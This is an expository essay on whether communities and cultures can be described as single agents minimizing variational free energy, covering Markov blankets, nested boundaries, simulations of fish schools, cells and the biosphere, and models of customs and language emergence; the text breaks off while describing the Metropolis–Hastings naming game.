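# Do societies and cultures minimize free energy as single agents?

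## What it means to say that a system minimizes free energy

The free-energy principle is a mathematical account of what systems that persist have in common. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, introduced it about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain, and he and his collaborators have since extended it to single cells, whole organisms and natural selection. In its general form, it is the claim that any system that keeps a stable statistical boundary can be described as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy, and so as modelling its surroundings. In *Five Fristonian Formulae*, Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) say the principle covers systems ranging from organelles and cells to societies.

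Some proponents of the free energy principle hold that a community or a culture is itself an agent with a model of its world. Critics answer that above the level of the individual, the mathematics only redescribes what people do. Most of the terms in this debate come from statistics, and several of them (surprise, belief, and free energy itself) also have everyday or physical meanings that mislead.

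### Surprise, and a bound on it

Suppose a town council has to judge whether its river will flood, and its only evidence is a gauge that reads high or low. Whether a flood is coming is a hidden state, s. The reading is an observation, o. A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and the observations they produce, and the usual way to write one down is to multiply a likelihood by a prior:

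p(o, s) = p(o | s) p(s)

Suppose the council's prior probability of a flood is 0.1. The gauge reads high with probability 0.9 if a flood is coming and 0.2 if not, for example because of debris or a shower upstream. The overall probability of a high reading is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln p(o), and does not require anyone to feel surprised. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a high reading has a surprise of 1.309 nats, against 0.315 for a low one. A council with a different model would assign the same reading a different surprise. An event's surprise is therefore defined only relative to a model, which is already awkward to specify for a society.

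Bayes' rule gives the belief that the council should hold after a high reading: 0.09 / 0.27, or one in three. Variational free energy scores whatever belief it does hold, q(s):

F = KL[q(s) || p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The second term is the surprise. The first is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case how far the council's belief is from the exact posterior given by Bayes' rule. The divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so F can never be less than the surprise. This is what it means to call free energy an upper bound on surprise.

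If the council ignores the gauge and keeps its old belief of 0.1, the divergence is 0.150 and F = 1.459. If it moves to one in three, the divergence falls to zero and F drops to 1.309, the lowest value any belief can give for that reading. If it jumps to 0.9 because it confuses the gauge's hit rate with the chance of a flood, F is about 2.01, higher than if it had kept its old belief. This confusion is common. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) gives the example of a medical test with 95 per cent sensitivity, where a positive result still leaves only a 6 per cent chance of disease.

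The council can compute F without already knowing the posterior it is trying to find, even though the posterior appears in the formula. This is because F also equals the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s), which depends only on the belief and the generative model. Computing F this way saves no work with one gauge and two hidden states, but it saves an enormous amount in larger models. By de Vries's count, computing the surprise for a model with 80 unknowns, each with ten possible values, requires summing over 10^80 combinations, so in practice people look for a belief that makes F small and accept it as an approximation.

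Free energy also equals complexity (how far the belief has moved from the prior) minus accuracy (how well the belief predicts the reading). For the council that updates correctly, complexity rises by 0.201 nats and accuracy by 0.351 nats, so free energy falls by 0.150 nats.

A change of belief can reduce only the divergence. To reduce the surprise without adopting a new model, the council has to change what it observes, for instance by opening a sluice so that the gauge reads low. Perception and action are therefore two ways of reducing the same quantity, which accounts for much of the theory's appeal.

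### The boundary and the steady state

The council in the example has a generative model by stipulation. Under Friston's principle, anything that persists is supposed to have one, and this claim depends mainly on two conditions.

The first is a boundary of a statistical kind. A Markov blanket is a set of states which, once known, makes inside and outside statistically independent. Write μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket:

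p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the same condition as a factorization of the whole system's probability distribution. The blanket consists of sensory states and active states. In *On Bayesian mechanics* (2023), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues define sensory states as influenced by external states but not internal ones, and active states as influenced by internal states but not external ones. For the council, the river is external, the gauge reading is sensory, the sluice setting is active, and the council's files and the councillors' thoughts are internal. Someone who already knew the history of the gauge and the sluice would learn nothing more about the river by asking the councillors. If a councillor can see the river from the window, this blanket is wrong, and the sensory states should include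 that view.

Ramstead and colleagues stress that such a boundary lies in the space of a system's possible states, and only sometimes coincides with something physical such as a cell membrane. *Answering Schrödinger's question* (Ramstead, Badcock and Friston, 2018) gives a well-chosen set of nodes on the World Wide Web as an example. We can ask whether a society minimizes free energy only because the boundary doesn't have to be physical.

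The second condition is a steady state, in which the probabilities of a system's states no longer change, though the states do:

∂p(x, t) / ∂t = 0

A river rises and falls all year, but the share of days it spends at each level may stay the same for decades. The steady states here are also out of equilibrium, so the system keeps circulating through its states instead of settling into balance.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, go from these conditions to inference in a few steps. They begin with a system whose states x change through a regular flow f(x) plus random noise. Noise alone would scatter the states ever more widely. If the distribution nevertheless holds steady, something in the flow must offset the scattering, and (leaving out a correction term) the flow has to take the form

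f(x) = (Γ + Q) ∇ ln p(x)

where ∇ ln p(x) points towards more probable states. The part with Γ, the strength of the noise, climbs in that direction. The part with Q circulates among equally probable states and leaves the distribution alone. More probable means less surprising, so the system drifts, on average, towards lower surprise. The boundary then ensures that the flow of the internal and active states depends on the outside only by way of the blanket, and the same drift therefore holds for them in their own right.

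Belief enters the account only when we assign each internal state a probability distribution over external states, q(η), and read the internal state as encoding it. We can then rewrite the drift as a descent on variational free energy. De Vries acknowledges that the dynamics do not force this step and that more than one assignment is possible. Friston and colleagues stipulate an assignment, setting q equal to the exact posterior at the most likely internal state, so that the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprise. Because this inference is exact by definition, it cannot be bad, unlike the council's belief, which could be bad and add 0.150 nats to its free energy.

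"Belief" here means only a probability distribution, as Ramstead and colleagues say; it doesn't have to be true or false in the way a sentence is. They and Friston also use a second version of the mathematics, which assigns probabilities to whole paths through time and doesn't require a steady state. Both versions have a very wide scope. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* describes the core claim as exceptionally ambitious because it implies that, for any two coupled systems that meet the conditions, one can describe the first as inferring the states of the second.

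### A principle and a way of building models

Friston and colleagues themselves write that the principle is "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which one can use to derive the flight of a ball but not to learn how to throw. No observation can refute the free energy principle, because it is a piece of mathematics. A researcher who wants a refutable theory has to commit to a specific generative model of a specific system, and the theory then succeeds or fails with that model.

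Active inference is the theory of perception and action as inference under a generative model, and researchers use it to build and fit models of agents. It grew out of the free energy principle, but *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) points out that one can use it to model behaviour regardless of one's view of the principle. A psychologist who fits an active-inference model to people's choices in a gambling task can find that it fits badly, or that a rival model fits better. So "the council minimizes free energy" may be a description that applies to anything with a persistent boundary and so needs little evidence, or it may be a hypothesis about how this council learns and decides, which could be false.

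Active inference needs one more quantity, because F scores a belief against a reading that has already come in, and a planner has to compare futures that have not. Expected free energy scores a course of action, or policy, π. In de Vries's version it is the sum of two terms:

G(π) = KL[q(s | π) || p̂(s)] + E[H(o | s)]

The first term, risk, measures how far the states that the agent predicts under the policy diverge from the states it prefers, p̂(s). The second, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty (entropy, H) about what the agent will observe in the states it expects to reach.

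Suppose the council has read the gauge and would like floods to have a probability of 0.01. It predicts a flood with probability one in three if it waits and 0.05 if it opens the sluice. The risk is then 0.905 for waiting and 0.041 for opening the sluice. Ambiguity slightly favors waiting, at 0.442 against 0.492, because this gauge is less reliable when no flood is coming. The total is still much lower for opening the sluice, at 0.533 against 1.347 for waiting.

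Waade and colleagues split expected free energy differently, into the information an action should bring and how well its expected observations match the agent's preferences. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of a system's future internal and active states as the system converges on its steady state, which connects it to the free energy principle. All these versions represent an agent's preferences as expectations, so to model a society this way, a modeler has to specify what the society expects.

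Free energy here is different from thermodynamic free energy, which is the part of a system's energy that can do work and is measured in joules. F gets its name from a shared form, since it also equals an average "energy", −ln p(o, s), minus an entropy. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) states that the quantity in Friston's principle is not a physical free energy. Friston and colleagues locate the difference in the entropy term, which measures the spread of a belief about the outside, not the disorder of the system's own parts. For example, when the council rightly became less sure, moving from 0.1 to one in three, its free energy fell while the entropy of its belief rose from 0.325 to 0.637 nats.

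Proponents have sometimes connected variational free energy with thermodynamics. Ramstead, Badcock and Friston wrote in 2018 that minimizing average variational free energy entails minimizing thermodynamic entropy, and Parr, Da Costa and Friston argue in *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* (2019) for an explicit link between the inference a system performs and its energetics. Such a link does not make variational and thermodynamic free energy the same quantity, and a society that minimized the former would not burn less fuel as a result.

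### Three things the sentence can mean about a society

"A society minimizes free energy" might mean only that each of its members does (the aggregate claim). Under the free energy principle, this is almost automatically true, because people persist and have boundaries. Under active inference, it is a hypothesis about how people learn and choose, and much research on social behaviour pursues it. Waade and colleagues divide this research into studies of what a single agent must model to deal with others and studies of how interacting agents shape one another's beliefs. Neither kind of study requires a society to contain anything besides people and their interactions.

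It might instead mean that the members together carry out one inference about a shared variable, whether or not the group has a boundary or acts. The clearest case so far for this distributed-inference claim is in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026), which simulates schools of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. Each simulated fish swims more slowly where it is darker and otherwise just stays near its neighbours and turns with them. No fish estimates which direction is darker. Yet the difference in speed between two fish carries information about how the light changes along the line between them, and a third fish off that line adds information about the other direction. Heins combines these differences, first within patches of the school and then across patches, into a single posterior over the direction and steepness of the darkness gradient.

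In schools of 64 fish, the combined estimate points in almost exactly the right direction (the cosine of the angle between estimate and truth averages 0.97, where 1 is perfect). In schools of 256, which stretch over water where the gradient varies, the average cosine falls to 0.54. Shuffling the speeds among neighbouring fish reduces accuracy to near zero, so the information lies in how fast the fish at each position swim. The posterior also becomes overconfident as schools grow. At 128 fish, the squared errors of the patch estimates are about three times as large as the posterior implies.

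It is still a hypothesis that the school's own motion carries out these updates, rather than only containing the data from which an outside statistician can compute them. Heins acknowledges this and describes a test that would settle it, which is to find physical quantities of the school that correspond to the belief and check whether they change as the updates require. Heins also sketches how the school might act on its posterior, which would take the case beyond distributed inference, but no one has tested whether the school optimizes expected free energy either.

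The strongest reading is the group-agent claim that the collective has its own Markov blanket and generative model, and acts on that model. A town that was an agent in this sense would be affected by its surroundings through its sensory states and act on them through its active states. Its actions would reduce free energy under its own model, which could differ from every resident's model.

The aggregate claim does not entail that a society minimizes free energy as a single agent. Suppose each household in a valley watches the water in its own cellar and builds its own wall, which pushes the flood next door. Every household may be competently minimizing its own free energy, but it does not follow that the valley itself observes anything, does anything or has a belief about the river. The households' free energies can be added up, and if their models are independent, the sum is the free energy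 of a joint model that is the product of the separate models. But this product contains no relation between one household and the next, so it adds nothing to the separate models, and calculating it does not establish a boundary between the valley and its surroundings.

De Vries, who favours the idea of agents made of agents and wants to engineer them, gives three further conditions for a group of agents to be an agent itself. First, the members must influence each other only through their blankets, so that the outward-facing parts of those blankets jointly screen the inside of the group from the outside. Second, events within each member must run faster than events between members. This difference in speed permits a coarse-graining, a rule that turns the detailed states of the members into a few group-level quantities. Third, the group as a whole must have its own steady state. These conditions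 concern how the members fit together and don't follow from how well each member predicts its own surroundings, so the same households in the valley could meet all three or none.

Even a group with a boundary might have a poor model. Waade and colleagues remark that an emergent group agent need not have a suitable generative model of its environment, particularly when nothing has selected the group for acting well. A group could also minimize free energy without its members doing so, at least if minimizing free energy means active inference. Heins's fish update no beliefs of their own, so if the school turned out to act on its posterior, it would be an agent whose members are not agents in that sense.

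A critic of collective minds can accept the aggregate claim, and probably the claim about the fish too. The dispute is over the group-agent claim, which its defenders base largely on the idea that Markov blankets nest inside larger ones, from the cell to the culture.

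## The argument that communities and cultures are agents in their own right

In *Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018), Ramstead and colleagues built a general approach to living things on nested blankets and called it variational neuroethology. Neuroethology is the study of how nervous systems produce the natural behaviour of animals. The variational version combines the free-energy principle with four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked of any trait: what it is for, how it evolved, how it develops in an individual, and what mechanism produces it. The principle puts only modest limits on what a living system can be like, so the particulars have to come from answering those questions. The proponents claim that a community that keeps itself going does so by the same dynamics as an organism that keeps its temperature steady, but they don't claim to derive any given custom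 or institution from the mathematics.

### From cells to groups

The argument starts from the claim that whatever lasts has a Markov blanket. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* applies the principle to any system stable enough for an observer to identify it over time. A monastery or a speech community would seem to qualify.

The parts of such a thing also persist, so they have blankets of their own. Ramstead and colleagues give the example of a collection of cells. The interior of one cell can affect the interior of another only through the two cells' surfaces, which are their blankets. An account of how the cells organize themselves can therefore leave out the interiors and describe only the exchanges between blankets.

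Those exchanges are sparse. Each cell interacts directly with only a few others, so some cells end up between others and the outside. The epithelium, a sheet of cells that surrounds an organ, lies between the organ's inner cells and the rest of the body. It forms the organ's blanket, and each of its cells has a blanket of its own. The organ therefore has the same structure as a cell. The reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to cells, so it also applies to organs in a body and to bodies in a group. If people affect one another only through what they perceive and do, and each interacts directly with only a few others, some members of a community should stand between the rest and the outside world.

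Every step of the argument depends on direct influence between people being sparse. If all the people in a region influenced one another directly, no subset of them could screen off the others, so the region would contain no communities in this sense. Friston calls dense connectivity "the killer" in an interview, *Karl Friston — Functioning Brains and Psychotic Societies*.

Ramstead, Constant and colleagues (2019), in *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems*, describe how to find the blankets. One starts with a matrix that records which states influence which. The most densely connected state and the states most closely coupled to it form the interior of the first unit. Its blanket consists of the states that influence the interior, the states that the interior influences, and any other states that influence the latter. One sets this unit aside and repeats the procedure until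 every state belongs to a unit. Ramstead and colleagues note that the method would work on the links in a social media network, though they don't try it on one. They also specify in advance how many internal states a unit has, so the researcher's choices affect where the boundaries fall.

### Why larger things run slower

Coarse-graining builds the units at one level from those at the level below. Each higher-level state is a mixture of the blanket states below it, and the coarse-graining keeps only the mixtures that change slowly.

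Suppose two bakeries face each other across a street, and let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts by which their prices for a loaf depart from the customary price. Each baker drifts back towards custom slowly, at a rate of 0.1 per day, and towards the other's price quickly, at a rate of 0.9 per day:

dx₁/dt = −0.1 x₁ + 0.9 (x₂ − x₁)

dx₂/dt = −0.1 x₂ + 0.9 (x₁ − x₂)

Averaging the two equations gives the behaviour of the street's average departure from custom, m, and subtracting one from the other gives the behaviour of the gap between the bakeries, g:

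dm/dt = −0.1 m

dg/dt = −1.9 g

Any gap halves in about nine hours, while a shared departure from custom takes about seven days to halve. Someone who visits the street once a week sees a single price with a little noise around it, and that noise is the bakers' deliberate responses to each other. Ramstead and colleagues describe the same change between scales in general, with purposeful fluctuations at one scale becoming fast random fluctuations at the next. Distance has a similar effect, because events that span longer distances usually take longer.

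The same mathematics applies at each level, but the mechanism can differ. On this account, brains reduce free energy by passing predictions and prediction errors between layers of cortex. Evolution reduces it by keeping some variants and eliminating others, which Ramstead and colleagues interpret as Bayesian model selection, a way of comparing whole models by how well they account for the data. A culture reduces it by bringing up its members to share expectations about which signals are reliable enough to deserve attention. A society's lack of neurons is therefore not an objection to the argument. An opponent has to show either that the society doesn't meet the argument's conditions or that meeting them doesn't amount to agency.

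In 2018, Ramstead and colleagues supported the cultural case only with argument. They leave open how to bring cultural practices into their account of the human mind, and suggest starting with scientometrics, the quantitative study of scientific publishing. A discipline's theories would be its generative model, and its failed predictions would be a measure of its free energy, but they don't carry out that analysis. They also write that human beings minimize more free energy across scales than any other species, but they give no measurement.

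### Whether the boundary is found or chosen

If blankets nest, a person lies inside many of them at once, for example those of a household, a firm and a town. In *Multiscale integration*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019) ask which boundary is the real one. Their immediate concern is a dispute about where the mind ends. Internalists such as the philosopher Jakob Hohwy hold that it ends where the brain's sensory inputs begin, while externalists include the body, tools or surroundings. Ramstead and colleagues reply that no boundary is privileged, and that the relevant one depends on the phenomenon and on what the researcher wants to explain. Mental arithmetic depends mainly on what happens inside the head. Walking depends mainly on the body, and driving depends largely on the car, the road and traffic customs.

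The argument is meant both as a claim about what exists and as advice about method. The claim is that a system's own dynamics produce its boundaries, and researchers discover them. The advice is that researchers can give priority to whichever boundary suits their question. The two are compatible, just as a cartographer's choice of scale determines which inlets of a coastline appear on the map but doesn't create the inlets.

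However, some of the proponents' writing fits the methodological reading better than the ontological one. Ramstead's doctoral thesis, *Have we lost our minds?* (2019), describes the boundaries of cognitive systems as "multiple, nested, and interest-relative", which seems to make the boundaries themselves, and not only the choice among them, depend on the researcher's interests. In *Multiscale integration*, Ramstead and colleagues treat the generative model mainly as a tool for studying a system, while the system itself embodies only its current best guess about the outside. They allow that free energy "may or may not exist", and assign the causal role to the "action-guiding beliefs of organisms and groups of organisms". The group-agent claim needs the ontological reading, because a town that is an agent has its boundary whether or not anyone studies it, and its beliefs affect what it does.

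Ramstead and colleagues also hold that a system of nested blankets has a single generative model and a single free energy, which is the sum of the free energies at all its scales. Adding up the free energies of households with unrelated models showed nothing about the valley they lived in, but the proponents have in mind a more demanding case, in which the parts share a model and supply one another's evidence. They illustrate it with a simulation of eight cells that Friston and other collaborators first published in 2015. All eight cells start with the same generative model, a stand-in for shared genes, which specifies what a cell should sense and signal at each position in a target shape. Each cell starts without information about its own position, moves about, and infers where it belongs from the others' signals, so it can settle only as the others do. The target shape is the arrangement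 with the lowest total free energy.

The simulation shows that individual cells can build an ordered whole through inference. But the programmers gave every cell the plan of the whole, and the ensemble's free energy is just the sum of the cells' free energies, so the result doesn't establish that the ensemble believes anything that the cells don't.

Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, come closer to modelling a collective belief. They simulate ensembles of agents, which stand for neurons, and find that ensembles with a suitable shared model encode information about an array of stimuli. An observer can recover this information from the pattern of the group's activity. Ramstead and colleagues say that the account applies to any group of living systems with a shared generative model, and they describe the nesting as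 running "from cells to societies", but they again argue for the extension to human groups without simulating it. As with Heins's fish, the recoverable information supports the distributed-inference claim but does not settle whether the group acts on that information.

### Groups and the places they shape

Commentators on the 2018 paper asked whether social phenomena last long enough, or hold together well enough, to have Markov blankets. In *Variational ecology*, Ramstead and colleagues concede that their earlier account did not explain how large ensembles organize themselves into higher-level blankets. They answer that groups get much of their stability from their niche, the part of the environment that organisms shape and are shaped by.

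The main example is a desire path, the dirt trail that appears where people keep cutting across a park. Each walker wears the grass down a little. Eventually a newcomer who doesn't know the neighbourhood can follow the trail to the far side, and doing so wears it down further. In terms of expected free energy, the trail lowers ambiguity because it makes the outcome of one course of action easier to predict. Earlier walkers have in effect done part of the newcomer's planning. Irrigation does something similar on a larger scale by letting a farming population cope with climate swings that could otherwise ruin its food production.

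Ramstead and colleagues then reverse the roles and treat the niche as the system that models the people. Its sensory states are what people do to it, and its active states are the possibilities for action, or affordances, that it offers them. Its internal states are the physical features that past activity has altered, such as the worn grass, and these model people's regular behaviour. A lawn does this better than a concrete pavement because feet leave marks on it. The marks of a volcanic eruption don't count, since they carry no information about the organisms. Ramstead and colleagues note that "sensing" and "acting" have only their statistical meaning here.

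This partition puts the people outside and makes the park a model of its walkers, which is different from proposing that the walkers form an agent. Elsewhere in the same paper, Ramstead and colleagues draw the boundary around the people together with their paths and tools, with a blanket that separates one such niche from another. The group-agent claim requires this second boundary. They argue that the whole must look like a system minimizing free energy if it and its parts keep returning to a characteristic range of states. Their conclusion therefore depends on a kind of stability that they don't measure.

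Their example of an institution is easier to apply. An employee who deals only with colleagues corresponds to an internal state, a receptionist who takes outside calls to a sensory state, and a press officer who issues statements to an active state. The institution's goals emerge from everyone's dealings, and each employee has to answer to them. These goals correspond to an implicit generative model at the higher level. The staff could work far apart and still belong to one system, as the soldiers of a battalion do in another of the authors' examples.

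A proponent could answer the worry about transience by pointing to the parts of a community that last. Thousands of people may enter a city every morning and leave every evening, but the streets, timetables and working routines remain. If these slower features form the city's boundary, it can outlast the daily commute, just as a body outlasts the replacement of its cells. Researchers could investigate whether they do by studying patterns of influence in an actual city. So far, the support for variational ecology consists of argument, illustration and the eight-cell simulation, which the 2019 paper presents again.

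### The biosphere as a worked case

Proponents have come closest to a working model for a collective much larger than any society. In *Future climates*, Rubin, Parr and colleagues (2020) formalize the Gaia hypothesis that life and the climate together keep the Earth habitable. They treat the metabolic rates of the biosphere as internal states and solar radiation at the Earth's surface as the external state. The internal and external states affect each other through global temperature and through two active states, the greenhouse effect and the planet's reflectivity. They claim that the climate's steady state depends on the Earth having such a Markov blanket.

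Rubin, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *An elementary form of agency at planetary-scale*, put a version of this into a simulation. The internal state is the mass of living matter, the active state is carbon dioxide, the sensory state is surface temperature, and the external state is net incoming radiation, after reflection. They ran the model 100 times for 200,000 simulated years and discarded the first half of each run so that it could settle. For each combination of blanket values b, they estimated the most likely biomass, μ(b), and the most likely radiation, η(b), and fitted a function σ from one to the other:

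σ(μ(b)) = η(b)

If there is such a function, one can read the biomass as an estimate of the radiation. The average correlation between this estimate and the actual radiation was 0.88. When the surface temperature was set to 320 kelvin and then released, carbon dioxide fell and the temperature returned to its usual range in about 750 years.

In a control run where biomass varied independently of the carbon cycle, the correlation dropped to 0.001, so the tracking depends on how the model connects biomass and radiation. However, when Rubin and colleagues deleted only the two terms through which biomass removes carbon dioxide, the correlation was still 0.74, although the slope of the fitted function changed sign. They do not count that case as active inference. It shows that internal states can carry a good deal of information about the outside even when they can no longer act on it, so a high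 correlation by itself is weak evidence of agency. Tracking was also much weaker in a version with separate high and low latitudes, where the most balanced settings gave correlations of 0.41 and 0.15. Rubin and colleagues call the model heuristic and exploratory, and present the result as a proof of concept.

The biosphere is also an easier case than a community because it exchanges mostly radiation with its surroundings, whereas a community has neighbours, trade and migrants. *Resurrecting Gaia*, which also treats the biosphere as a system with a blanket and a steady state, classifies human behaviour that unbalances the blanket as "maladaptive or pathological". This judges the parts of the larger system by their effect on its persistence. The mathematics describes how a system persists but doesn't supply that standard, so applying it to citizens and their state would need a separate defence.

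### What the argument needs from a society

The argument extends claims about organisms to human communities, using simulations of cells, neuron-like agents and the climate as analogies. For it to succeed for a given community, at least five things must be true of that community, and each could be false. The list includes de Vries's conditions for an agent made of agents, with the observations that would count against them.

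1. **The community has a blanket.** There is a set of sensory and active states b, such as what its traders, officials and media receive and send out, for which I(μ; η | b) = 0. The quantity I is the information that inside and outside still share once b is known. Private channels that bypass b would count against the proposed boundary.

2. **Influence is sparse enough to pick out the boundary.** A researcher who maps who affects whom should find roughly the same community after changing the settings of the partition, including the number of internal states. If each setting yields a different community, the boundary reflects the settings.

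3. **The group-level quantities are slower than the members' dealings.** They should return to their usual values more slowly after a disturbance, as the average price did on the bakers' street. They should also predict their own future about as well as a detailed record of the members would, because otherwise the coarse-graining has thrown away something that matters.

4. **The community is in a steady state over the period in question.** If its group-level states take decades to settle, a few years of records can't confirm this. Steady growth in population or wealth would count against it, unless the researcher can define the states in a way that allows for the growth.

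5. **The community acts on a model of its own.** Its internal states must carry an estimate of the outside, and changing that estimate must change what the community does. The group-level model should also predict responses that the members' separate models, together with their known interactions, do not.

The same boundary has to pass all five tests over the same period. A nation's laws might define its clearest boundary, its language might contain its slowest-changing quantities, and its central bank might produce its best estimates of the outside world. These don't make the nation an agent unless they belong to one system with one Markov blanket.

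## Accounts of culture that need no collective agent

A community could fail all five of these tests and still have a culture. Its members would still share words and customs, many of which would outlast them. Two lines of research explain how, and both use the mathematics of generative models and free energy. One locates culture in individuals' expectations and in the surroundings they shape. The other treats a language community as performing one inference over shared signs, which is a version of the distributed-inference claim. Neither requires the community to have a Markov blanket or to act.

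### Customs as expectations

Four-year-olds hold biases about ethnic groups that match those of their society, usually without being taught them. Children from minorities typically prefer the dominant group to their own. In *Cultural Affordances*, Ramstead, Veissière and Kirmayer (2016) ask how people pick up a culture's expectations with so little instruction.

Their answer starts from affordances, or possibilities for action. A natural affordance depends on a reliable correlation in the world. For example, an unpaved road affords a trek to an animal that can walk. A conventional affordance also depends on what people expect of one another. A red light affords stopping because drivers share a rule, not only because cars tend to stop at one.

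A population's niche contains far more affordances than anyone could respond to at once. Which ones engage a person depends on that person's interests and state, and on what Ramstead and colleagues call regimes of shared attention, which are patterned practices that direct attention to some things and away from others. What people attend to affects what they learn to expect. Their expectations then guide what they notice and do, and other people learn from watching them.

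Constant and colleagues (2019), in *Regimes of Expectations*, give this idea a formal active-inference model. They hold that some expectations are in people's brains and others are in the environment. A driver at a junction relies on learned traffic laws, but also on the lights, the other cars and the pedestrians. *Thinking Through Other Minds* (2020), by Veissière and colleagues, takes a related approach. Nomura and Horii (2026), in *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference*, summarize it as treating the acquisition of norms as free-energy minimization under a model of what others expect. This account requires minds that represent other minds, but not a group mind. *Skilled we-intentionality* similarly describes acting in line with a local custom as a matter of each person's sensitivity to what others in the group expect.

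A staircase in a railway station can illustrate how such expectations keep a custom going. Suppose a newcomer doesn't know whether people here keep left or right, and considers the two equally likely. She assumes that four people in five follow the custom, whichever it is. She watches three people, and two of them keep left. The probability she should give to left being the custom is

0.8² × 0.2 / (0.8² × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.8) = 0.8

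She therefore keeps left too, and the next newcomer may learn from her.

Let x be the share of regular users who keep left. Suppose a tenth of the users leave each year and newcomers take their places. A newcomer who follows the majority of three people keeps left with probability 3x² − 2x³. When x is 0.9, this probability is 0.972, so the newcomers follow the custom more uniformly than the people they replace. If a disruption pushes x down to 0.7, x climbs back. It keeps falling only if it drops below one half, and then the opposite custom takes over. Without such a drop, the custom is as strong after fifty years as it was at the start, though only about one in two hundred of the original users is left.

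This custom has a steady state and recovers from disturbances, although the model contains only individuals who watch three people and then decide. Persistence and recovery therefore don't favour the group-agent claim over its rivals. Painting an arrow on the left-hand side could make the custom sturdier, because someone who arrives when the staircase is empty could learn from the arrow. An arrow could also be used to change the custom. Ramstead and colleagues distinguish two ways to change the affordances available to people: altering the material environment and letting people learn new abilities.

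Ramstead and colleagues present the loop between attention and expectation as a hypothesis. The research on children shows that they learn cultural expectations early and mostly without instruction, but not that they do so by minimizing free energy. Other theories of learning could also explain the staircase.

### A simulated society with no group-level variable

People also make new things, which change what others learn. Nomura and Horii simulate both directions of influence with 14 agents, arranged in two clusters of seven with a few links between the clusters. Each agent remembers up to 7,000 "artifacts", which are pairs of numbers, and uses a neural network to infer what each artifact represents. Each agent also has a social prior, p_social(z), an expectation about representations that it forms through exchanges with its neighbours.

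Each of the 5,000 steps has four stages. An agent creates six new artifacts. It decides whether to replace items in its memory with its neighbours' creations. It compares interpretations with its neighbours while they attend to the same artifacts, and accepts or rejects theirs. Finally, it retrains its networks on the results. When it retrains, it minimizes a variational free energy:

F = KL[q(z | o) || p_social(z)] − E[ln p(o | z)]

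When it creates, it looks for an artifact that minimizes an expected free energy in which the first term has the opposite sign:

G = −KL[q(z | o) || p_social(z)] − E[ln p(o | z)]

Learning thus pulls an agent's interpretations towards what its neighbours have led it to expect. Creation favours artifacts that those expectations don't cover, as long as the agent's own model can still account for them. Unlike the G the town council used to decide about the sluice, this G has no term for preferred outcomes.

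At first, any two agents' interpretations of the artifacts differed by about the same amount. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, interpretations became more similar within clusters than between them. After about step 2,000, the clusters also began to differ in which artifacts they treated as similar. The three agents that linked the clusters drifted between them without settling into either.

Interpretations spread in both directions within each cluster throughout the run, while exchange between the clusters declined in the second half. Creations spread more selectively. Within a cluster, only a few pairs accepted each other's creations at any one time, and these pairs changed. Two of the linking agents, one from each cluster, accepted each other's creations throughout. Late in the run, one of them often shared creations with the other cluster but no longer did so with its own. The artifacts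 in each cluster first converged on a common pattern, and then individual agents departed from it and began making things that no agent had made before.

Nomura and Horii also ran a version in which agents neither created artifacts nor took them from others. In that version, the match between the structure of the artifacts and that of the agents' interpretations declined steadily after step 500. When agents did create artifacts, the match stayed at about 0.65 or higher, averaged over five runs, so creation kept their shared interpretations in line with the artifacts around them.

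The groups follow the two clusters that Nomura and Horii built into the fixed network. The simulation therefore shows how a division in who talks to whom can become a division in how people see things, but it doesn't show groups forming where there were none. No variable in the program stands for a group or a norm. Nomura and Horii call the norm that an observer would see in each cluster an epiphenomenon, but say it still regulates what agents do. Strictly speaking, an epiphenomenon has no effects, and in this program the effects they attribute to the norm come from the social prior inside each agent.

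### One inference over shared signs

Collective predictive coding gives the whole community a single shared variable. Predictive coding is the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model when the predictions fail. Taniguchi (2024), in *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, extends it to a group of brains, and proposes that human language forms as people jointly infer signs that help to predict what all of them perceive. For K people attending to the same object, the generative model in its simplest form is

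p(w, z₁, …, z_K, o₁, …, o_K) = p(w) ∏ₖ p(zₖ | w) p(oₖ | zₖ)

where w is the sign, oₖ is what reaches the senses of person k, and zₖ is that person's internal representation of it, or percept.

A system that could inspect every percept could infer w by standard methods, but Taniguchi points out that "no such super system exists". The members need a way to infer w together while each has access only to their own percept. *Symbol Emergence as an Interpersonal Multimodal Categorization* provided a method that later papers call the Metropolis–Hastings naming game. It is named after a standard algorithm for drawing samples from a probability distribution. The algorithm proposes values at random and accepts or rejects them so that, in the long run, each value comes up in proportion to its probability.

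*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings naming game* describes the game for two players in roughly these steps:

1. Both players look at the same object, and each forms a percept.
2. The speaker draws a word w* at random from their own posterior, p(w | z_S), and says it.
3. The listener compares w* with the word w that they currently use for the object, and accepts w* with probability r = min(1, p(z_L | w*) / p(z_L | w)).
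4. The listener updates what they expect to perceive when each word applies.
5. The players swap roles.

The listener never finds out what the speaker perceived, or how sure the speaker was. The speaker gets no reward for success.

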